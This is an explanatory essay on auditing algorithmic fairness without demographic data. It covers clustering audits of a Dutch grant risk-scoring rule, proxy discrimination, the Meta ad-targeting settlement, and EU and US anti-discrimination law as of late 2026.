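
In the Netherlands, researchers have compared an audit that used learned groups with demographic statistics on the same decisions. From 2012 to 2023, the agency responsible for student grants used a simple scoring rule to help choose which students to investigate. The grant was for students living away from their parents, and some claimed it by giving an address where they did not live. The rule assigned scores from 0 to 180, with higher ones for vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents.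 Scores of 60 or more counted as high risk.

The rule never used ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background came under suspicion more often. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologized for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an unsupervised tool could have detected the problem without demographic data. The tool starts with all the students in one cluster. It finds the cluster in which the outcome, here a high-risk classification, varies most, and splits it into two groups, each containing students with similar characteristics. It repeats this until further splits would make the clusters too small. For 214,599 students from 2014, it produced three clusters.

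The researchers then estimated the share of students in each cluster with a non-European background, meaning that they or at least one of their parents were born outside Europe. For this they used statistics from an earlier audit, which the agency had requested from the national statistics office. These statistics show how common a non-European background was for each combination of education, age and distance from parents.

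| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Education | All at university | More often higher professional | More often vocational |
| Classified as high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The cluster in which the rule classified the largest share of students as high risk also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues report a similar result for 2019, when only vocational students were eligible. They conclude that the tool can highlight groups that deserve investigation when demographic data are unavailable.

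This was an easy test for the tool. The rule calculated its scores from education, age and distance, and the tool formed its clusters from the same three characteristics, splitting them where the rule's classifications were most uneven. The tool was therefore almost certain to find that the rule treated some combinations more harshly than others. Anyone who had read the rule could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would be prominent among those treated more harshly.

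The clusters alone do not show that this was unfair to an ethnic group, and vocational students might have claimed the grant improperly more often. The demographic statistics made it possible to link the clusters to students' backgrounds. If the rule classified students within each cluster at the same rate whatever their background, the figures in the table imply that it labeled about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of other students. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because background and risk scores may be related within a cluster.

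The statistics also help explain how the rule produced the gap. A non-European background was more common among vocational students and among those living within 10 km of their parents, and the rule gave both groups higher scores. But it was also more common among students aged 23 or over, and the rule gave higher scores to younger students, so the age criterion alone may have reduced the gap. An auditor who had only the clusters could not have known which criteria to question.

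Demographic statistics do not settle the legal question either. EU law permits a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. To judge this, an auditor would want to know how often the rule was right about each group. The agency had manually checked only 3,179 students, so Holstege and colleagues compared how often the rule classified students in each group as high risk, not how often it was wrong. They accept that the tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination by itself and describe it as a starting point for human experts.

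### Chance findings and unstable groups

An algorithm that searches for badly treated groups can find some by chance. If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 clusters that do not differ, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Holstege and colleagues add two safeguards to the original version of their tool. They form the clusters using 80% of the data and test for differences in the other 20%, so a chance pattern in the first part is unlikely to recur in the second. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would allow a risk of 0.25%. In their trials, the safeguards together prevented the tool from reporting differences that did not exist.

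A real difference between groups may still be unstable. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, examined this using recorded categories in US census survey data and four prediction tasks, such as predicting income. Tomar identified the combination of race and sex for which a model was least accurate, then repeated the audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of records. That group changed in 58.4% of comparisons. Several groups had similar accuracy, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

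Those groups at least had fixed definitions, whereas learned clusters can change in membership as well as order. This happened with the chest X-ray clusters when researchers used a different network for the representations. A developer who fixes the model for the worst cluster might find that the next audit produces different clusters, and would then have no simple way to tell whether the original problem was gone. Reusing the same clusters in later audits would make the results comparable, but those audits might miss new failures.

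Tomar also found that missing demographic labels had little effect on which method of reducing bias an audit recommended. Hiding some or all of the labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and used all of them to measure the results, so the finding does not show that an audit can be done without demographic data.

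Checking fairness by race or sex separately can miss harm to combinations of the two. In 69.9% of cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or sex by at least one percentage point, it also widened a gap between combinations of race and sex or lowered accuracy for the worst-off combination. Much of this is noise, since reruns of an ordinary model gave a rate of 55.0%. Nearly all the difference between these rates came from one method, which adjusts the decision threshold for each group and lowered overall accuracy. Tomar recommends publishing every such rate alongside the rate from ordinary reruns. This comparison would be at least as useful for audits based on clusters.

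### Groups that nobody can name

The Dutch clusters are easy to describe because the tool formed them from three familiar characteristics. But a cluster based on the 1,024 numbers in an X-ray model's representation may be impossible to describe except by listing its members. A patient could not tell from ordinary knowledge whether they belonged to such a cluster, or find others in the same position. They would also struggle to dispute the grouping, since no one could say what would make it wrong.

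European anti-discrimination law is a further obstacle, because its directives protect particular characteristics, such as ethnicity, sex, age and disability. Someone a model treats badly because they fall in a certain cluster may have to show that the cluster corresponds to one of these. Holstege and colleagues note that some provisions are more open, including the EU Charter's guarantee of equality before the law, but a claimant would still need to explain what the members of the group have in common. Researchers can sometimes work this out afterwards, as they did when they found that a cluster contained many patients with pacemakers. Until they do, a cluster is more useful for finding a model's errors than for supporting a legal complaint.

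### Fairness toward estimated groups

When demographic records are missing, developers can estimate each person's group from other data, such as their address, and compare the estimated groups. Errors in these estimates affect the measured gap. In the example at the start of this section, suppose an estimate correctly identifies 80% of group B and 90% of group W, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. It labels 240 people as B, of whom 160 really are, and the model makes 56 errors among them, a rate of 23%. Among the 760 people labeled as W, the error rate is 11%. The measured gap is therefore 12 percentage points, although the true gap is 20.

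The estimate can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose half of group B lives in a segregated neighborhood where the model's error rate is 45%, and the other half lives elsewhere and has an error rate of 15%. An estimate based on address might place only the first half in group B. The audit would then compare 45% with about 11% and report a gap of 34 points. As Wang and colleagues warn, a weak proxy can make bias appear smaller or larger than it is, and an auditor without true labels cannot tell which has happened.

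The risk is greater when the same estimated groups are used both to correct a model and to judge the correction. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) proposes a method for data in which the sensitive attribute is not recorded. The method assumes that some available features depend on that attribute, and uses a mixture model to calculate each person's probability of belonging to each hidden group. It subtracts from every feature the part that a linear formula can predict from these probabilities, then trains a model while limiting how much its predictions vary with the estimated groups.

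Lin and Booth give mathematical conditions under which the method can recover the hidden groups. But a mixture model finds whatever groups best fit the features, and these might be age groups when the developer is concerned about race. Feature selection is another weakness, because the method tries several groupings and, for yes-or-no outcomes, can keep the one with the smallest disparity. Developers who applied that criterion to the error rates in the opening example would choose the two clusters, which have no gap, over groups B and W, which have a gap of 20 points.

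Another approach avoids estimating demographic groups by improving results for whichever group does worst, an idea derived from the philosopher John Rawls. Without some limit on what counts as a group, the worst-off group in the opening example is the 140 people the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that training on such a group may do little for disadvantaged communities and can make a model oversensitive to unusual cases.

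The other approach is individual fairness, which requires a model to give similar people similar predictions. It needs no group labels, but someone has to define similarity. If two job applicants have equal ability but attended schools of different quality, a measure based on exam results may treat them as dissimilar and so allow different predictions for them. Wang and colleagues add that applying the same requirement to everyone can restrict predictions for some groups more than others, and may widen existing disparities.

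### What EU law allows

Whether auditors have to rely on such estimates depends partly on the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not age or gender. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a wider exception, which took effect in July 2026.

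The new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. For this second group, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The preamble to the European Union regulation gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, which could prevent certain groups from using public services. The processing must be strictly necessary, and an organization that relies on the exception must:

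- establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective;
- limit reuse of the data and protect them with up-to-date security and privacy measures;
- restrict access to authorized people and not share the data with other parties;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed the data.

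The limits of learned groups matter legally because of the condition about other data. If clustering could effectively replace demographic labels, an organization could hardly claim that it needed the labels. The organization could respond with the two-cluster example, in which an audit by cluster can miss a gap completely. Aggregate statistics like those in the Dutch case may be harder to dismiss as a substitute, because they are less sensitive than individual records and revealed the pattern fairly well. The ban on sharing could make it difficult for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis, and deletion could prevent an organization from using the same records to check a later version of its model.

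The exception permits testing but does not require the newly included organizations to test. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to look for and address harmful bias, but the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk obligations for many systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers can use the exception to prepare in the meantime.

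Data protection authorities had wanted tighter limits, with such processing allowed only where the risk of harm from bias was sufficiently serious, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The rules may change again because the EU is also revising its data protection law. Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, netzpolitik.org reports in *Digitaler Omnibus*.

### US rules on credit

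US federal credit rules restrict demographic data for some purposes and require it for others. Wang and colleagues describe Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rules that require lenders to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using information about their race, color, religion, national origin or sex. A lender without this information can look for racial gaps only by estimating applicants' race.

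A US rule change in 2026 weakened one reason to check for disparities between groups. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules on equal credit, effective July 21. Disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The guide adds that it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation of the law.

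In business lending, by contrast, federal law requires certain lenders to report data on credit applications from small businesses and from businesses owned by women or members of minorities, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. In 2026 the CFPB narrowed this requirement to lenders that make at least 1,000 small business loans a year, up from 100, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. These lenders have until January 1, 2028 to comply.

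## When a learned feature counts as a proxy for race or sex

A lender that may not use an applicant's race can still use the applicant's postcode, which may reveal much the same thing. A proxy is a variable or learned feature that stands in for a protected characteristic, but people disagree about what "standing in" means. A feature might count as a proxy for race if:

- it correlates with race;
- it is functionally equivalent to race, so that replacing one with the other would leave nearly all decisions unchanged;
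- it helps with prediction only because of what it reveals about race;
- someone uses it because of race, for instance to exclude a group without naming it.

A feature can be a proxy on one of these definitions and not on another.

### Postcodes, breast density and unnamed dimensions

Suppose two towns each have a north and a south postcode, with 1,000 borrowers in each. The table shows how many borrowers fail to repay their loans.

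| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, north | 10% of 800 | 20% of 200 | 12% |
| Town 1, south | 10% of 200 | 20% of 800 | 18% |
| Town 2, north | 12% of 800 | 12% of 200 | 12% |
| Town 2, south | 18% of 200 | 18% of 800 | 18% |

In both towns, someone could guess a borrower's group from their postcode with 80% accuracy. But in Town 1, postcode helps predict default only because it reveals group. Among members of the same group, default is equally common in the north and the south. In Town 2, postcode predicts default equally well within each group, perhaps because a large employer in the south has closed.

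Postcode does not match group exactly in either town. A lender that refused everyone in group B, instead of everyone in the south, would reach a different decision for 20% of borrowers. But if the lender chose postcodes in order to avoid group B, that motive would make postcode a proxy in both towns.

Real cases are usually less clear than Town 1. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts default from where applicants shop, bank and live. These features are predictive partly because they reveal race, which in the United States is linked to segregation, inherited wealth and access to mainstream credit. A definition that required all of a feature's predictive value to come from race would exclude most such features. Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on what other data the lender has. If differences in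 savings explained the gap between the groups in Town 1, a lender with data on savings might find that group membership no longer predicted default.

Breast density is a proxy for race only in the weak sense that the two are correlated. Even combined with age, it predicted race poorly in Gichoya and colleagues' mammograms. Dense tissue raises a woman's risk of cancer and can hide a tumor, so density is informative even among women of the same race, and radiologists have a medical reason to consider it. A ban on every feature that correlates with race would prevent them from using it. The type of image also matters, since breast tissue on a chest X-ray reveals a good deal about the patient's sex.

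Researchers can use a probe to measure how strongly an unnamed dimension, such as one of the 1,024 numbers in an X-ray model's representation, correlates with race or sex. If they have demographic labels, they can also check whether the dimension still predicts disease within each group. A single dimension is unlikely to be equivalent to race or sex, but a weighted sum of many may be, so testing them one at a time could miss a proxy. Motive is harder to apply as a test because nobody chose the dimension. Training kept it because it reduced errors, and researchers would again have to check its predictive value within each group to find out whether it did so only by revealing race.

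### Can a technical test settle the question?

Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, argues that no technical test can determine what makes a variable racial. US law encourages programmers to leave race out of their models, so they must decide which of the remaining inputs are proxies for it. Nearly every input correlates with race to some extent, so programmers need a further reason to remove postcodes but keep other inputs. Gamal argues that this reason is moral and political.

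Courts have not defined "proxy" consistently. In *Rice v. Cayetano*, the US Supreme Court reviewed a rule that let only descendants of people living in Hawaii in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. It held that ancestry was a proxy for race there, even though the two did not match exactly. Yet in 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas described laws that helped freed slaves as race-neutral, because not all Black people had been enslaved. In a case about a Chicago-area sheriff who kept people in jail after judges had granted them bail, an appeals court accepted neighborhood and arrest history as plausible proxies. It did not decide whether pending charges, which also differ by race, were a proxy too. Another appeals court ruled against a Black woman who lost a job offer because she refused to cut off her locs, reasoning in part that a hairstyle is not an immutable trait.

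Gamal argues more fundamentally that such variables have helped define race itself. Nineteenth-century census takers had instructions to classify people of mixed White and Native American descent by the community they lived in. Courts settled disputes about a person's race by looking at features such as hair texture and nose shape. If neighborhood and hair helped determine who counted as White, race is not a separate trait that merely correlates with them.

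Gamal objects that a statistical method meant to remove proxy effects treats race as separable from features that people have used to assign it. Developers using this method train a model with race as an input, then give everyone the same average value for race when they use the model. Yang and Dobbie (2020) propose such a framework in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*. In Town 1, a model trained without group would predict a 12% risk in the north and 18% in the south. A model trained with group would learn that group explains the whole difference, and would predict 15% for everyone once group was set to its average. In Town 2, the predictions would remain 12% and 18% under this method.

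Someone who favors statistical tests can accept this history and reply that we can test for proxies without a theory of what race is. The test only has to measure how a feature relates to the racial labels people use now, whatever produced them. In Town 1, postcode doesn't help a lender predict default among people with the same label, even if neighborhoods once helped to determine the labels. Intuition is also a poor alternative, since Gamal herself cites work by the legal scholar Talia Gillis showing that a postcode may reveal less about race than inputs that nobody would suspect. And if a regulator publishes a numerical limit, people can at least dispute it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, for example, discusses legal tests of a variable's "proxy power", including a rule that would cap it.

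The reply shows that tests can provide relevant facts, such as whether a lender is in Town 1 or Town 2, that moral argument could not reveal. But it doesn't settle which test to use or where to set the limit. In Town 2, the average predicted risk is 16.8% for group B and 13.2% for group A, even after the statistical correction. Statistics can't determine whether a lender may act on that difference. Gillis suggests examining a model's outcomes instead of its inputs, but as Gamal points out, someone then has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

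### Facebook's "ethnic affinity" groups

The best-known dispute over learned groups as proxies began in October 2016, when ProPublica journalists found that housing advertisers on Facebook could exclude users with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". The company, now called Meta, said it did not collect users' race directly. Its algorithms inferred these affinities from what people did online, the same way they identified people interested in cooking.

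The Fair Housing Act prohibits advertisements that indicate a preference based on race. Civil rights groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued, arguing that the affinity groups were proxies for race. An advertiser who excluded the African American group would presumably have done so because of race, even if the group didn't closely match users' own identities. The group's name made this easy. If the same users had been in a group called "segment 418", an advertiser would have had no obvious way to select them by race, but excluding them would have had the same effect.

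In Gamal's account, Meta said in November 2016 that it would disable the use of the affinity groups. Advocates reported that the problem persisted, and in 2018 a federal housing official filed a complaint. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and settled with Meta that month. Meta agreed to remove targeting options that described protected groups or were "semantically or conceptually related" to them. The government could review the names of the remaining options, but the agreement protected Meta's confidential information about how it formed the groups. Advertisers for housing, jobs and credit could no longer target people by age or gender, or within a radius of less than 15 miles.

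Meta also agreed to build a system that compares the people eligible to see a housing advertisement with those who actually see it. The system estimates users' race from their surname and location, using census data. If 30% of the eligible audience is Black but only 15% of the people shown the advertisement are, it adjusts delivery to bring the shares closer together. But if the advertiser's choices have already reduced the Black share of the eligible audience to 5%, the system adjusts delivery toward 5%.

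Gamal mainly criticizes the settlement for dealing mostly with what the groups were called and leaving Meta free to create them. She also argues that groups like these are racial proxies because a company constructs them to distribute opportunities unequally. This definition covers groups whose members share nothing that anyone would recognize as race. It draws attention to Meta's power over housing and jobs, but it makes it harder to distinguish a group that recreates an existing racial inequality from one that creates a new inequality.

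### Networks that infer a withheld attribute

Meta's system openly estimates race to reduce a disparity. A neural network may do something similar without being designed to. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) studied networks trained to satisfy demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The networks predicted labels such as "smiling" or "attractive" from photographs of faces. During training, a penalty discouraged differences between groups, but the networks never received a person's group as an input.

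The researchers tested 72 pairs of labels, treating one label as the prediction target and the other as the protected attribute. For each pair, they trained networks at 12 penalty strengths, then used a linear probe to recover the protected attribute. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62 of them. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was "male", the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

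To find out whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, one for the target and one for the protected attribute. They combined these into a single score,

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

where f is the score for the target, g is the estimate of group, and a₁ and a₂ are constants. The prediction is positive if F is above zero. Suppose g is 1 for men and 0 for women, a₁ is 0.5 and a₂ is 0. A face with an f of −0.3 then gets a positive prediction if g identifies it as a man's (F = 0.2) and a negative one if g identifies it as a woman's (F = −0.3). In effect, the network has a different threshold for each sex.

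This explicit formula matched the parity-trained networks' decisions about as well as retrained copies of those networks with a different random start. The researchers then replaced each person's g with the typical value for the other sex. For the networks closest to parity, this changed up to 30% of predictions of "attractive", while retraining alone changed about 7%. They conclude that the networks met the constraint by treating the sexes differently.

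A proof cited by Lohaus and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. It shows that the most accurate way to keep the difference in positive predictions between groups below a given limit is to use a separate threshold for each group. A network can learn to approximate those thresholds if the inputs reveal each person's group. Where parity required only a small correction, as for "smiling", few predictions changed and the researchers could not tell whether the network treated the groups differently. They also could not identify which people had lost out, because retraining alone changed some decisions. They did not test methods that remove group information from the representation, and did not expect the same result in the final layer of networks trained that way. But they suggest that such networks might still respond to group in earlier layers. Petersen and colleagues argue that marginal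 invariance can move the unequal treatment to those layers.

Age or income can also emerge in a representation when nobody has specified a prediction task. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (Bingham, Arussy and Aran, 2026) uses self-organizing maps, which arrange data on a grid. Each grid point has a prototype, such as a typical set of survey answers. For each respondent, the algorithm finds the closest prototype and moves it and its neighbors towards that person's answers. After many repetitions, similar people occupy nearby points. The researchers then added a third coordinate, the distance between each person's answers and the closest prototype.

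Researchers trained maps on 22 survey questions about ethics, without the respondents' ages. In Canada, no single question had a correlation with age stronger than 0.35, but the map's third coordinate had a rank correlation with age of 0.85. Across the five countries studied, this correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.85. In US census data, the correlation was 0.83 for age and 0.69 for income, even though the researchers had removed the columns most strongly correlated with each. Five other ways of condensing the data generally produced much weaker correlations. For capital gains, however, a standard neural network reached 0.40, close to the map's 0.43.

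If a dimension has an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of r with membership in one of two groups, and a share p of people belong to the first group, the group averages on that dimension differ by

|r| / √(p(1 − p))

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal groups, the difference is 1.6 standard deviations, so any system that ranked people by that dimension would favor one group heavily. A system that ignored it would not.

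It is unclear why the study's third coordinate, which measures how poorly the map fits a person's answers, follows age so closely. The mathematical argument concerns neighboring points on the grid, so it does not explain the result. Bingham and colleagues also tested only attributes with a natural order, and say that race and gender would require different measures. Their findings therefore show that an unlabeled dimension can correlate strongly with age, often a protected characteristic, but not that the same happens with race or sex.

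### How discrimination law would apply to a learned group

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from Black applicants. A model sorts the applicants into clusters, and the employer rejects everyone in one cluster of 200 people, 120 of whom are Black. The employer has then rejected 60% of the Black applicants and 10% of the others.

Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of discrimination in US law, means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. If the employer did not know the cluster's racial makeup, rejected applicants would struggle to prove disparate treatment. They could argue that the model had recreated race, but Banks and colleagues think courts would probably not call that a racial classification, because the Supreme Court defines the term narrowly. Lohaus and colleagues, by contrast, argue that treatment based on inferred race or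 sex can be disparate treatment. They also argue that networks that behave as if they had separate thresholds for different groups may break a US ban on using different cutoff scores in employment tests.

Disparate impact does not require proof of intent. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, a case has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice, here rejecting the cluster, caused a racial disparity.
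2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

The applicants need evidence of the cluster's racial makeup, but nobody has to name the cluster or decide whether it is a proxy. The dispute will probably be about accuracy, which Banks and colleagues expect defendants to offer as their justification. If the groups differ in job performance, there may be no equally accurate alternative with a smaller gap.

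An employer that discovers the gap and tries to reduce it may face a different legal problem. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled this was disparate treatment. Banks and colleagues warn that courts could reason the same way about an employer that retrains a model to narrow a racial gap. Other scholars they cite disagree, and the ruling may apply only when people have already taken a test. But if the warning is right, a model that recreates race without anyone's knowledge could be easier to defend in court than an attempt to correct it.

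EU law would probably treat using the cluster as indirect discrimination, as in the Dutch student grants affair. The rejected applicants would not have to prove intent. Once they showed that the rule disadvantaged a protected group, the employer would have to justify it. Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law also gives organizations more freedom to correct such disparities.

Using a feature that only members of one group can have may count as direct discrimination in the EU, which is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination. The usual example is an employer that refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant. This is direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. Few learned clusters are likely to be limited to one group in this way.

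### Enforcement in late 2026

The US federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it as far as possible. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on employment law, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to make decisions based on race. According to the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and liability should follow only where intentional discrimination is likely. A learned cluster would almost always pass this test, because training selects features for their ability to predict something.

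The opinion does not bind the courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. By October, though, the commission had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Applicants can still sue employers on their own, and Banks and colleagues mention current cases about the use of AI at work. People can also still bring disparate impact claims over housing, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2015.

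Legal protection against disparate impact is weaker for medical AI. Title VI of the same act forbids racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including most hospitals. But since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, only federal agencies have been able to enforce the disparate impact rules under Title VI. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ended the health department's use of the standard. If a hospital's model disadvantages Black patients without anyone intending it, they now have little prospect of federal help under Title VI.

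At least two lawsuits challenge the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's removal of disparate impact from its credit rules. On October 29, NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced one, brought on behalf of the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. States may replace some of the lost federal protection. NFHA (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

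### Groups that match no protected characteristic

Even strict enforcement would not help people whom a model disadvantages for reasons unrelated to race, sex or any other protected characteristic. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, gives examples such as dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens", as well as groups that no one could describe, defined by clicks, pixels or web traffic. Both North American and European law protect such groups only if someone can link them to a protected group, which Wachter says is rarely possible.

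Wachter considers whether existing law could extend to groups that algorithms create. Laws tend to protect characteristics that people cannot change, that are irrelevant to the decision, that have a history of oppression behind them, or that matter socially. Algorithmic groups usually don't meet these criteria. Dog owners, for example, chose to have dogs, and people whom an algorithm clusters together have no history of oppression as members of that cluster. These groups also don't fit the usual accounts of why discrimination is wrong, or the aim of reducing inequality between established groups.

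Wachter's alternative starts from what discrimination law is meant to protect, including people's freedom and their access to jobs, credit and services. Being refused a loan because of an unnamed cluster can do as much damage as being refused it because of ethnicity. Wachter also argues that membership of such a group is immutable in practice, even if it depends on behavior. People cannot change it if the criteria are opaque, vague or unstable, if the system assigns them to the group without their knowledge, or if no social concept exists for what its members share. A borrower who knew that a lender penalized late bill payments could pay on time, but one penalized for a combination of browser settings and typing speed would not know what to change, and the combination might be different next month.

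But lack of control cannot by itself make a criterion unfair. A woman cannot choose her breast density, but her doctor should still take it into account. Wachter's account can allow for this, because fairness also depends on whether a criterion is stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable. Breast density can meet these conditions, since doctors can measure it, explain it to the patient and say why it matters. An unnamed dimension may predict cancer just as well, but neither the patient nor the doctor could tell whether it reflected her tissue, her race or the hospital's scanner.

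Gamal would describe many of these new groups as racial, whereas Wachter would protect them without calling them racial. Wachter's approach makes it easier to distinguish the history of racial discrimination from new kinds of harm, as Banks and colleagues also want to do. But it would require legislators or courts to decide which of the many groups a model can form deserve protection, and a group may disappear when someone retrains the model.
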